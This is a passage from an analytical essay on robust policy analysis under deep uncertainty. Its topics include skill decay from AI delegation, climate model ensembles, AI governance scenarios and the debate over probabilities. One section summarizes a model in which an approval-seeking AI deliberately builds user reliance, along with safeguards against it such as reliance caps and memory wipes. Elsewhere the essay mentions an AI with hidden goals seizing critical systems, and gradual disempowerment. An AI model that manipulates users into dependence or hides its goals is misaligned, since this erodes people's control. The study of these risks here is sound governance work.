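Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that α is below 0.5. Uniform sampling gave that half of the range a 50% chance, so its runs get a weight of 1.5 and the others get 0.5. The failing share of the 20% rule then rises from 50% to about 63%. For someone who puts the chance at 25%, it falls to about 38%. When Ciullo and colleagues applied this method to flood protection along the Po River in Italy, different beliefs changed both the robustness of the measures and their ranking. Reweighting can't correct for a range that was too narrow, because the futures outside it were never run and have no results to weight.

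There is little evidence to help choose better ranges. The table compares some of the rates Park and colleagues use, and the share of tasks people would have to keep to retain half of full skill.

| Where the rates come from | β/α | Share to reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard values in the simulation | 0.60 | 55% |
| Fit to school mathematics scores | 0.31 | 38% |
| Fit to exams after students used GPT-4 | 0.047 | 9% |
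| Fit to airline pilots | 0.002 | 0.4% |

The low ratios for students and pilots are no reason for optimism, because in both fits the researchers set α to 1, whatever the unit of time, and estimated only β. They did the same for colonoscopy, where β is 0.020 per week, or about 0.087 per month. Since α is 1 in either case, switching from weeks to months more than quadruples the ratio. The researchers estimated both rates only from the mathematics scores, where the 95% interval for α runs from 0.008 to 0.038. If β stays at its fitted value of 0.004, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.5. That range includes the limit of 0.125, so we can't tell even from this estimate whether a 20% rule would work.

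### Adding the cost of forgone AI work

So far, giving people a larger share of the work has always been better, because the example includes no downside to it. But a larger share for people leaves less for AI to do. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this as an investment in which keeping less skilled workers engaged lowers the current output of an AI-assisted task but raises their future skill.

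The simplest way to include the cost is to add it to the failures:

Score = m + ρ × (share of futures that fail)

A lower score is better. In the first term, each reserved task counts as one task's worth of lost AI output. ρ measures how bad a loss of control is, where 1 is as bad as giving up AI altogether.

| How bad loss of control is (ρ) | Best share to reserve | Futures that still fail |
|---|---|---|
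| 0.25 | None | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 38% |
| 1 | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% |
| 3 | 61% | 8% |

The best share is zero (no rule) while ρ is below about 0.4, then jumps to 22% just above that point. Small rules do badly because the first 10% of reserved work rescues only 22% of the futures and the next 10% rescues 28%, so a planner who thinks the first 10% is worth reserving should also reserve the next 10%. A compromise between people who want no rule and people who want a 20% rule could be worse than either option by this measure. The jump depends on how the futures are spread over the square, so it may not appear in another ensemble.

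Beliefs about the futures now affect the choice as well as the score. With ρ at 1 and even weights, the best share is 35%. It rises to 43% for the person who gives slow learning a 75% chance, and falls to about 30% for the person who gives it a 25% chance.

A reserved task rarely costs a whole task's worth of AI output, because a person still produces something. How much depends on the skill that the rule preserves. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses a formula from Caosun and Aral that includes this effect. Without its term for diminishing returns, and with m as the share of work done without AI, it becomes

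Output = m × H + (1 − m) × (a + b × H)

Here a is what the AI tool produces regardless of its user, and b is the extra output that a skilled user gets from it. In a future where β is 5% of α, skill falls to zero without a rule, and output is a. With a 20% rule, skill settles at 0.8 and output is 0.16 + 0.8a + 0.64b. If b is zero, the rule raises long-run output only when a is below 0.8, meaning the tool alone produces less than 80% of what a fully skilled person would. If b is 0.5, the rule raises output as long as a is below 2.4.

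The case for mandatory practice is therefore strongest where human judgment improves the results of AI. If AI works many times faster than people and their skill doesn't improve its results, almost the whole reserved share is lost output, as in the simple score. These comparisons are also long-run. An organization loses output to practice immediately and benefits only later, if its staff stay.

### Comparison with the published simulation

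Park and colleagues simulated mandatory practice at a K of 0.90 and found that a 20% rule raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they describe as preserving 92% more capability. The increase is large relative to a low baseline, but people start the simulation with a skill of about 0.8 and still lose more than half of it under the 20% rule. Only the largest rule they tested, 40%, meets the 0.5 standard.

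At the simulation's standard rates, β/α is 0.6, so under the formula for H*, a 20% rule leaves people with no skill. Three features of the simulation make its result milder.

The main one is scope, the share of tasks that AI can do. The published equations leave it out, but a natural reading of its value of 0.7 is that people can delegate at most 70% of their work, and that the rule then applies to that part. The AI also fails in 5% of steps, which forces some extra practice. Under a 20% rule, the most that people could delegate would be

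0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.53

They would still do about 47% of the work themselves, and H* would be 0.32, close to the published 0.305.

The third feature is that the simulation stops after 200 steps, before skill has settled. The table compares this interpretation with all the published results. Its fourth column gives skill after 190 steps, the middle of the period over which the researchers average. These values come from solving the skill equation, including the relearning term, with an initial skill of 0.8 and delegation at its limit throughout.

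| Mandatory practice | H*, no scope limit | H*, with scope limit and AI failures | Skill after 190 steps, same limits | Published simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.528 |

The close match between H* and the simulation at 20% is partly luck, because the resting levels are too low for small rules and too high for large ones. Allowing for time reproduces the pattern better, although the calculation is still 0.04 to 0.09 too high wherever there is a rule. Scope and time probably explain most of the gap, but the published description of the simulation isn't detailed enough to explain the rest.

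The scope limit also affects how often the rule fails. If AI can do only 70% of tasks, a 20% rule fails in 16% of the futures on the square instead of 50%, and at a scope of 90% it fails in 32%. Much of the apparent success of mandatory practice in the simulation therefore comes from work that AI can't do, and that protection shrinks as AI improves.

Scope also makes the wording of a rule important. One AI-free day a week, the example Park and colleagues give, covers every kind of task. If a law instead required people to do 20% of all tasks, it would have no effect at a scope of 70%, because people already do the other 30%, and the skills that AI can replace would get no extra practice.

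Park and colleagues estimate that a 20% rule would lower productivity by about 20% on the AI-free days. Their results suggest a larger loss. If output is proportional to capability, people with a skill of 0.305 produce about a third of what an AI with a capability of 0.90 would on the same tasks, a loss of about 66%. For the loss to be only 20%, people would need to have kept a skill of about 0.72, which is more than even the 40% rule preserves.

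### Omissions from the example

The example holds delegation at its cap, so people reach the same resting skill from any starting level above zero. In the full model, they may never approach the cap. With K at 0.6, the standard rates, and the paper's starting values of 80% skill and 10% delegation, skill rises and delegation falls from the first step, and people end up autonomous without any rule. The example counts that future as a failure even with a 20% rule. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* finds the same contrast in its own equations, which have one stable outcome when delegation is fixed and two when it responds to performance. The example is therefore better suited to a society that already delegates heavily than to one that is just starting.

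The model also leaves out random shocks. Some would help. For example, if AI fails 5% of the time and people do the work themselves, the 20% rule fails in about 40% of futures instead of 50%. Other shocks could hurt, such as the sudden loss of a profession's teachers, which would lower α just when people most needed to relearn.

If people secretly use AI for half of the tasks reserved for them, a 20% rule becomes a 10% rule and its failing share rises from 50% to 78%. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* includes a penalty for detected AI use. The loss from AI work of skill θ is (1 − θ)² if undetected and 1 − θ, which is larger, if detected. For an AI of skill 0.9, these losses are 0.01 and 0.1. If inspectors catch half of the cases, this AI is about as attractive as an unpenalized one of skill 0.77. Even if they catch every case, people whose own skill is below about 0.68 still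 do better by delegating. The penalty also shrinks towards zero as the AI approaches perfection, so a regulator would need a fine that doesn't depend on the quality of the work to deter the use of a near-perfect AI.

Finally, the example assumes that everyone follows the rule. Suppose only half of the firms in a profession adopt a 20% rule, in a future where β is one tenth of α. Their staff keep a skill of 0.6, while skill in the other firms falls to zero. The average is 0.3, which fails the 0.5 standard, although the profession still has people who could train the rest. Adopters bear the whole cost of practice, while their rivals can hire the people they trained. If these higher costs shrink the adopters to a tenth of the profession, the average falls to 0.06.

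## When the equations themselves are uncertain

The delegation example varied how quickly people learn and forget, but it used the same equation for skill in every future. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) distinguishes parametric uncertainty, which concerns a model's input values, from structural uncertainty, which concerns the gap between a model's relationships and those of the real system. Sampling the inputs addresses only parametric uncertainty, because every future still contains the same mechanisms.

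The choice of equation can change how often a rule fails. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* uses a different equation, in which the resting level of skill also depends on forgetting relative to learning but never reaches zero while people keep some of the work. If that model's relative rate, Δ, is twice the example's β/α, skill settles below one half in the same futures under both equations, but how far below differs. Under a 20% practice rule with β/α at 0.3, people lose all their skill with the example's equation and keep 29% of it with the paper's. If failure meant a skill below 0.25, the rule would fail in 33% of the example's futures with the example's equation and in 17% with the paper's.

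Data may not settle which equation is right. Park and colleagues also fitted four models to the average mathematics scores of OECD countries in seven rounds of PISA tests. Their own equation explained 92% of the variation, and a logistic decline explained 88%. The two differ by only 1.7 points on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, and this is too little to rule out the logistic model. Yet the researchers say the logistic model predicts a gradual decline and a recovery once people stop using AI, while theirs predicts a sudden collapse that is very hard to reverse.

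### Several models in one ensemble

An analyst can treat the choice of model as one more uncertain input, which takes the value "model A" or "model B" instead of a number. The analyst then tests each policy in every model, using many sets of inputs. The models can have entirely different variables, but all of them must represent the policies and calculate the outcome that defines failure. If PRIM returns a box that excludes one of the models, the choice of equations helps determine whether the policy fails.

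Testing a different model structure takes more work than sampling inputs. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) points out that it often means changing the model's mathematics, and names no general tool for this except perhaps comparing existing models.

The share of models that favor a policy is not the probability that the policy is right, because it depends on which models researchers chose to build, and those models often share data and assumptions. For example, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* changes its model in seven ways, such as giving people several skills or letting them learn by studying the AI's work, and finds two stable outcomes each time, one with more skill and one with less. All seven versions assume that people lose skills they don't practice and delegate more when AI outperforms them, as do Park and colleagues. The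 agreement shows what follows from these assumptions but is not evidence that they are true.

The choice of variant can also change whether an outcome counts as a success. If people learn from the AI's work as fast as they forget, and the AI has a skill of 0.9, the low-skill outcome leaves them with a skill of 0.45 instead of zero. With a success threshold of 0.4, that outcome would count as a success.

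Climate scientists have dozens of models but, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), have not resolved how to combine them into a single projection. The paper describes an alternative from Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, in which policymakers choose a policy while recognizing that any of the models may be correct.

### A climate policy for 100 rival models

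*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with integrated assessment models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. It uses 100 models built by combining interchangeable parts from published work.

| Part | Versions | What the versions disagree about |
|---|---|---|
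| Society and economy | 5 | Population, growth and emissions without new policies |
| Climate | 2 | How much emissions warm the planet |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 2 | Whether net removal of carbon dioxide becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100 |
| Damage | 5 | How warming harms the economy |

For each model, the researchers calculated the path of emission cuts that would maximize welfare if that model were correct. They then tried each of these 100 policies in all 100 models. Within a model, they averaged over parameters that have published probability distributions, but they assigned no probabilities to the models themselves. They chose the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

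The robust policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. The policy that maximizes average welfare when every model has equal weight ends net emissions nearly thirty years after the robust one. Under the robust policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and stays at or below 2.6°C in every model. Across all the policies and models, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches a maximum of 5°C.

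Fast emissions cuts are more robust because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. A policy that emits about 500 billion tons more than the best policy for the model that turns out to be correct has about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the largest regret, of one that emits 500 billion tons less than that best policy.

Much of this difference comes from one damage module, in which warming slows economic growth. In the other four, warming lowers output only in the year of the damage. If warming takes 1% off each year's output, the economy is 1% smaller after 50 years than it would have been, but if warming cuts annual growth from 2% to 1%, the economy is 39% smaller. Regrets are highest when emissions are cut slowly and warming slows growth, and they are higher still if emissions without new policies are also high.

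Counting the growth module twice under different names would have shifted the equal-weights policy but not the minimax choice. But the minimax choice depends heavily on whether the growth module belongs in the set.

The models also share an assumption that may favor fast cuts. Both cost modules come from the same 2016 model and differ only in when net removal becomes possible, so the ensemble includes five ways of modeling damage but little variation in the cost of cutting quickly. If fast cuts could be far more expensive than that model assumes, the regret from cutting too fast would be higher. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cost models to choose from. They also tested only fixed paths, although a policy that starts fast and slows if damage proves mild might do better than any of them.

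The researchers report that ranking the candidates by average regret also leads to full decarbonization in 2050, and conclude that the result is not very sensitive to the form of regret. But a policy's average regret is the average of the best attainable welfare minus the policy's own average welfare. The first term is the same for every policy, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare, which is how the researchers found the equal-weights policy. They left that policy out of the 100 candidates. If they had included it, it should have had the lowest average regret, provided it faced the same limits on emission cuts. The argument for 2050 over the later date therefore depends on avoiding the largest regrets.

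### Losing control to an adviser

An analyst who wanted a similar ensemble for human control would need a model in which people lose control by some means other than losing skill. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) provides one. The AI in this model can only give advice, which people are free to ignore. But someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them once they prove reliable, and a year later follow every turn.

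Reliance, R, is the share of the time that a person does what the AI advises. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. Each round of advice changes reliance:

R in the next round = (1 − f) × R + g × (1 − R)

Here f is the rate at which reliance fades, and g is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering message might have a high g, and a plain answer has a g of zero. If every message has a g of 0.1 and f is 0.05, reliance approaches g / (g + f), or two thirds.

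Oberman measures control by the outcome that people can guarantee for themselves whatever the AI advises. In the paper's simplest example, a person wants to do a hard task and the AI steers them towards an easy one. The person can then guarantee only 1 − R of the full value. A well-meaning AI reduces this guarantee too, because the person could not fully resist if the advice turned bad.

The main result concerns an AI that maximizes its users' approval. Users who rely on it more also rate it more highly, so building reliance now can raise approval later. Suppose a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises reliance from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. If the AI discounts approval by 5% per round, the gains total 0.097 over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over 15. The AI therefore never builds reliance in a 15-round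 session, but does in a 16-round session. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the AI builds reliance for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47%, and then stops.

Neither testing the AI's individual answers nor measuring reliance on the first day would reveal this difference. Oberman proves that no limit on reliance checked only at deployment can rule out a nearly total loss of control, unless it accounts for how far ahead the AI plans.

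Two safeguards work better. The first is a cap on reliance, enforced from outside the conversation, which limits the loss of the guarantee. In the simple example, a 20% cap limits the loss to 20%. The general bound is much looser, and with a 5% discount it is informative only for caps below 5%. The second is to wipe the AI's memory regularly, which returns reliance to its starting level. If the wipes are frequent enough, building reliance is never worthwhile, although people who trust the AI from the start remain exposed. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice people have already followed.

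Oberman gives proofs and worked examples but doesn't measure how reliance grows in real users. Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature". It also leaves out that people often use advice to make a different plan. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route.

### Policies that both models can test

The two models differ in almost every part.

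| | Skill-decay model | Advice-channel model |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Rates of learning and forgetting, AI capability, social pressure | Rates at which reliance grows and fades, approval gained from reliance, how far ahead the AI plans |
| How people lose control | They can no longer do the work | They stop overruling the AI |
| The AI's goal | None needed | User approval |

An analyst could test some policies in both, while others have an effect in only one.

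| Policy | Effect in the skill-decay model | Effect in the advice-channel model |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a share of decisions for people | Provides practice | Caps reliance |
| Schedule regular periods without AI | Provides practice | Lets reliance fade, if f is above zero |
| Pay for teachers and training | Speeds up relearning | No counterpart |
| Wipe the AI's memory | No counterpart | Reduces reliance and the incentive to build it |
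| Stop rewarding the AI for approval | No counterpart | Removes the incentive to build reliance |

The first two policies are the natural ones to test in a joint ensemble. A policy that performs well in both models has better support than one that performs well in two skill-decay models, because the two models use different mechanisms. "No counterpart" means only that a model lacks the relevant variable. Scoring a memory wipe as useless in the skill-decay model would penalize the policy for a variable the model omits.

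The same policy may also need to be stronger in one model than in the other. If failure means falling below half of full skill in one model and below half of the full guarantee in the other, reserving 20% of decisions prevents failure in half of the delegation example's futures. In Oberman's simple example, the same reserve still allows reliance to reach 80%, and only a reserve of at least 50% is sure to prevent failure.

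Running the models as alternatives also assumes that only one mechanism is at work. Oberman notes that people's unassisted ability can decline with disuse, which the model leaves out and neither safeguard prevents. Suppose a person follows advice 40% of the time, makes their own decisions the other 60%, and has kept half of full skill. Both their share of decisions and their skill meet a standard of at least one half. But if the value of their own decisions is proportional to their skill, they can guarantee only 0.6 × 0.5, or 30% of the full value. A third model that combined both mechanisms would reveal this failure.

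### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out a whole class of mechanisms. The feedbacks in these accounts all make the problem worse, and people hardly react as they lose influence. Jedlička considers this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier generations. The European Union, China and the United States also have different institutions, so they may not follow the same path.

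The best reply is Kulveit and colleagues' argument that protest becomes less effective as automation advances, because the state depends less on people's cooperation and can predict and preempt opposition. People may also have less reason to protest, since an automated government could bring lower crime and better public services. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, concludes that such laws must pass before governments lose their incentive to respond to citizens.

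This reply leaves room for early resistance, so the dispute is largely about timing. Jedlička expects people to react to the prospect of powerful AI before it arrives, while strikes and votes still have force. The "social singularity" is Jedlička's term for the point at which such reactions redirect AI's development. The historical evidence that resistance succeeds is mixed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers often had only a short-lived effect, that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

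Public anger could speed up the loss of control. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that move from one visible crisis to the next. Human deliberation looks too slow, so officials delegate more to AI, and the experts who could have planned ahead handle emergencies instead. In Sahoo's simulations, standard remedies such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. Those dates depend on the assumption that outrage leads to more delegation, which the simulations do not test.

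### How a social feedback changes the failure region

The delegation example can show why this disagreement matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people start with a skill of 0.8 and that delegation changes by 2 percentage points for every 10 points their skill is below full. Resistance lowers delegation, while outrage of the kind Sahoo describes raises it because officials exempt more work from the practice rule. Failure again means that skill settles below 0.5.

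| Reaction to lost skill | Futures in which a 20% rule fails | Futures in which a 40% rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19% |
| Resistance | 29% | 13% |
| Resistance that starts only when skill is below 0.3 | 50% | 19% |
| Outrage that increases delegation | 78% | 29% |

The failure rate of the 20% rule is 29% or 78%, depending on the direction of this one feedback. Late resistance doesn't change the rate, because skill has already fallen below 0.5 by the time people react, and the resistance stops before skill can recover to that level. It can still leave people with more skill than they would have had without it. The 40% rule depends much less on how society reacts, which is a reason to prefer it if its extra cost is acceptable.

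Outrage also makes the starting level of skill matter, which it did not in the original example. The 20% rule fails in 78% of futures if people begin with a skill of 0.8, and in 87% if they begin with 0.2. A limit on β/α alone can therefore no longer separate success from failure, and the analyst would have to add starting skill to the inputs before running PRIM.

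## Proposals to use these methods in AI governance, and the dispute over probabilities

The delegation models in the last two sections are small, but several people have proposed larger ones for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Max Reddel's online essay *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* recommends exploratory modeling for AI governance and for other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war.

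A follow-up sketched the model this would need. Like the carbon tax model, it would be agent-based, and its agents would be AI developers, regulators, international bodies, the public and the AI systems themselves. The uncertain inputs would include how fast AI capabilities grow, how many laboratories work in secret and how willing the public is to push back. The policies would include licenses for developers, audits, better security at leading laboratories, and chips that save occasional snapshots of the AI system they are training. Analysts would find the worst futures, use an evolutionary algorithm to search for good policies in each, and test those policies in tens of thousands of other futures. Policymakers would then receive a set of options with different trade-offs.

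So far the proposal only lists what a model would contain. The model would also need equations for effects such as how much a regulator's audit slows a developer down, and there is little data on that. Some of the suggested measures, such as how closely AI behavior matches human values, have no agreed unit. When a reader asked what such an analysis had concluded, Reddel knew of no attempt at one.

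A 2026 proposal focuses more on who would use the results. It calls for an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, which AI governance think tanks could adapt, themselves or through a consultancy, to test their own plans. In one example, China besieges Taiwan, and a think tank might have two days to reach particular officials, with one policy ready for an incoming Democratic government and another for a Republican one. The number of cases grows quickly. The proposal lists three kinds of Chinese action, four possible outcomes for Taiwan's chip factories, and three preparations that the United States may or may not have made, which alone give 3 × 4 × 2³ = 96 combinations.

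The author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. RAND's automation study had already applied robust decision making to AI policy, but it tested economic incentives, not responses to a crisis. No shared model of the kind proposed seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Five written scenarios

The British government already tests AI policies against several futures, but it uses written scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI might develop by 2030.

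For the first edition, in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. Each has a score from 1 to 5, so there are 15,625 combinations, and the scenarios cover five of them.

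In the mildest scenario, "Slow Burn", progress slows and people give AI systems limited autonomy. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems are generally safe but push people out of most decisions and many jobs. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, has hidden goals and holds significant control over critical systems. The scenarios leave out any response from the British government so that officials can test how well their own policies would work.

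Testing a policy against five scenarios can show that it fails, but often not why. Suppose a rule on human oversight works in four of them and fails in Take-Off. That scenario combines the fastest progress with weak security, little cooperation and heavy job losses, and any of these could have caused the failure. An ensemble would vary these factors separately and include combinations that the scenarios neglect. For example, GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely adopted, although laws or public distrust could prevent that.

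Written scenarios have an advantage where nobody knows the equations. Slow Burn includes hostile states that use AI agents to persuade voters, and a policy team can discuss that threat in a workshop without first estimating how many votes it would change. Analysts could also combine the approaches by using the office's six uncertainties as a starting list of model inputs.

### Whether robustness needs probabilities

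GO-Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. But whether or not a government pays to prevent the Take-Off scenario, it acts as if it had some idea of the odds. Critics make the same point about robust decision making.

"Robust satisficing" is the norm of choosing a policy that does well enough across many futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether it seems reasonable only because people implicitly assign probabilities to those futures, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. For example, a policy that fails in only 100 of 1,000 futures is still unsafe if those 100 are the most likely to happen.

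In the online discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, defenders reply that analysts sample evenly to avoid missing important outcomes, which doesn't require believing that all futures are equally likely. This is a good defense of sampling evenly to search for failures, but a poor one for ranking policies by the share of futures in which they succeed, because such a ranking gives every sampled future the same weight.

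One participant would openly accept equal weights. On this view, someone with no evidence favoring any of n outcomes over the others can give each a probability of 1/n and calculate expected values as usual. In the participant's example, acting leads to a gain of 1,000, a gain of 500 or a loss of 500, while doing nothing leads to zero. With equal weights, acting has an expected value of about 333, so it is better than doing nothing.

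Others objected that equal weights suit a lack of evidence, or evidence that balances exactly, but not conflicting evidence that nobody knows how to weigh. The weights also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If GO-Science's five scenarios are equally likely, Take-Off has a probability of 20%. Splitting Slow Burn into two versions would lower that to 17% without any new evidence about AI.

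The example does not require equal weights. Acting is better on average if the probability of the loss is below 50%, even if the only possible gain is the smaller one, and worse if that probability is above 67%, even if the only possible gain is the larger one. Only people who estimate a probability between those figures need to consider how likely each gain is.

### Fewer probabilities to judge

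Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains why philosophers and policy analysts often talk past each other in the dispute over probabilities. Decision theory usually starts from a finished table, with a row for each action, a column for each possible state of the world, and a consequence in each cell. It offers rules for choosing a row. Methods such as scenario discovery mostly help people build the table, and they often leave the final choice to discussion.

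Groves and Lempert's study of Californian water shows how scenario discovery reduces the need for probabilities. Their model of demand had 16 uncertain inputs, and they tested 24 strategies. The base plan was the strategy that did best under the state's official projections. Scenario discovery found two boxes in which that plan failed, "Soft Landing", where it built too much supply, and "Rapid Growth", where it built too little. All other cases were grouped into a third state, so people had to judge the probabilities of three states instead of a distribution over 16 inputs.

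The simpler table is also less exact. The Rapid Growth box had a density of only 61%, so the base plan succeeded in 39% of the runs inside it. A quarter of the failures fell outside both boxes. To work out the chance of failure, someone who knows how likely Rapid Growth is must still judge the relative likelihood of the futures inside it.

Helgeson identifies two other ways that judgments enter the table early. Experts set the range for each input, and an input with a wider range is more likely to appear in a box's description. The boxes also show where the base plan fails, so they may be a poor guide to the alternatives. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the search with a different plan as the base, but that produces several tables and no rule for choosing among them.

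### A threshold of 4%

Once there is a table, analysts can calculate a threshold like the one in the carbon tax study. Suppose a safeguard, such as keeping enough trained staff to take over from an AI system, costs 2 units in every future and prevents a loss of 50 in one scenario. If p is the probability of that scenario, the safeguard pays on average when

50 × p > 2, or p > 4%

| Probability of the scenario | Expected loss without the safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Average gain from the safeguard |
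|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 4% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose experts' estimates range from 1% to 20%. An expert who says 5% and one who says 20% would both adopt the safeguard, so the group only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 4%.

They may still disagree on that question, because the range includes the threshold. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle it, since the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 4.5%. If the lowest estimate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would fall to 3.2%, which is too low to justify the safeguard.

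Analysts can also keep the whole set of probabilities instead of averaging it. One cautious rule is to compare the policies by their highest expected loss across the range. That loss is 10 without the safeguard and 2 with it, so analysts using this rule would choose the safeguard. If they instead kept the existing policy unless every estimate supported a change, they would reject the safeguard because of the 1% estimate. Keeping the whole set avoids false precision, but people still have to choose a rule.

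The loss of 50 is a value judgment. Someone who considers a permanent loss of human control ten times as bad has a threshold of 0.4%, which is below all the estimates. If the safeguard prevents the loss only half of the time, the threshold doubles to 8%. If the scenario is a box with a density of 61%, like Rapid Growth, and the futures inside it are equally likely, the threshold is about 6.6%.

The group could also look for a cheaper safeguard. If it cost 0.4 units, the threshold would fall to 0.8%, and all the experts would have reason to adopt it without changing their estimates.

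### When remote cases decide

Another objection is that trying to do well in every future gives too much influence to far-fetched ones. A participant in the discussion of Reddel's essay called minimizing regret "fanatically worst case-focused".

People who adopt the safeguard regret at most the 2 units they spent. People who don't adopt it could regret 48, the loss of 50 minus the 2 units they saved. A rule that minimizes the largest regret therefore favors the safeguard whether the scenario has a probability of 10% or one in a million. At one in a million, spending 2 units on the safeguard prevents an average loss of only 0.00005 units.

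Reddel agreed that focusing on extremely unrealistic cases would be counterproductive, and suggested using formal methods to select scenarios and letting the people affected share in the choice. But excluding a future because it is too unlikely requires a judgment about probability. The objection is therefore strong against the rule of minimizing the largest regret, but weaker against robust decision making in general, which doesn't require that rule. If an analyst reports the 4% threshold, people who think the scenario has a one-in-a-million chance can see that they have little reason to buy the safeguard.

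Some defenders compare a robust policy to a bridge that can hold many times its expected load. The extra strength protects against problems the engineers didn't foresee. The comparison is a good reason for some margin, but it doesn't determine how much. Engineers can learn from the many bridges that have stood or fallen, but AI governance has no comparable record.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why concern for robustness should lead people to settle for a good-enough policy. Suppose two policies meet a minimum standard in the same 900 futures, but one produces much better results in all of them. A strict satisficer has no reason to prefer the better one, though someone seeking the best policy by a measure that accounts for robustness would choose it. Analysts can avoid this problem by reporting both how often each policy meets the standard and how well it performs.

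Other researchers would rather estimate the probabilities directly. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, for example, aimed to estimate the probability of risks from very powerful AI. Critics say that attaching exact numbers to unprecedented events creates false confidence. Modelers can partly answer this by entering a judgment such as "likely" as a range of values instead of a single number.

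This work could complement robust decision making, which shows how precise an estimate has to be. For the safeguard, an estimate of "between 8% and 15%" would be precise enough, because the whole range is above 4%. An estimate of "between 3% and 5%" would be narrower but would not settle the choice, because it includes values above and below 4%.

### Signposts that appear too late

Both AI governance proposals rely on adaptive policies, which need signposts that people can see in time. The 2026 proposal warns that people may not see them in time where companies or governments keep their AI work secret. The first visible sign may come when it is already time to act, so organizations would have to prepare for many events that never happen.

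Suppose the safeguard comes in two stages. Preparation costs 0.4 units, and completion, which happens only if a signpost appears, costs another 1.6. The signpost also appears as a false alarm in 10% of futures outside the dangerous scenario.

| Share of dangerous futures in which the signpost appears in time | Probability above which the two-stage safeguard pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
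| 10% | 11.2% |

With a reliable signpost, the two-stage version is worthwhile at a probability well below the original safeguard's 4% threshold. Even a signpost that misses half of the dangerous futures lowers the threshold. But a signpost that appears in only 10% of dangerous futures provides no information, because it is no more common in them than in safe futures. In that case, it would be better to commit the full 2 units at the start, if the safeguard is worth having at all.

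### Shared models and shared mistakes

A shared model could also lead many organizations to make the same mistake. Suppose each of three think tanks has a 20% chance of overlooking some danger. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all rely on one model that has a 20% chance of leaving it out, the chance that they all miss it could be as high as 20%.

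The 2026 proposal acknowledges this risk but argues that the benefits outweigh it, and suggests that the think tanks could coordinate to reduce it. They could also test their plans in several models with different mechanisms, which would be safer but would save less work. Written scenarios carry a similar risk. GO-Science wants its five scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across government, so several departments could miss the same danger if all five omit it.

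Publishing the model could also let AI companies predict what the think tanks will recommend and reach the relevant officials first. The author thinks it is too early to worry much about this.

### Limited uptake

Even in fields where these methods are well established, few decision makers use them. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, attribute this slow adoption partly to the lack of a catalog of what is available. To make one, they surveyed the field's professional society, whose mailing list reaches more than 1,400 people, and added suggestions of their own. The catalog contains 16 tools, such as software packages, and 28 resources, such as guides and games.

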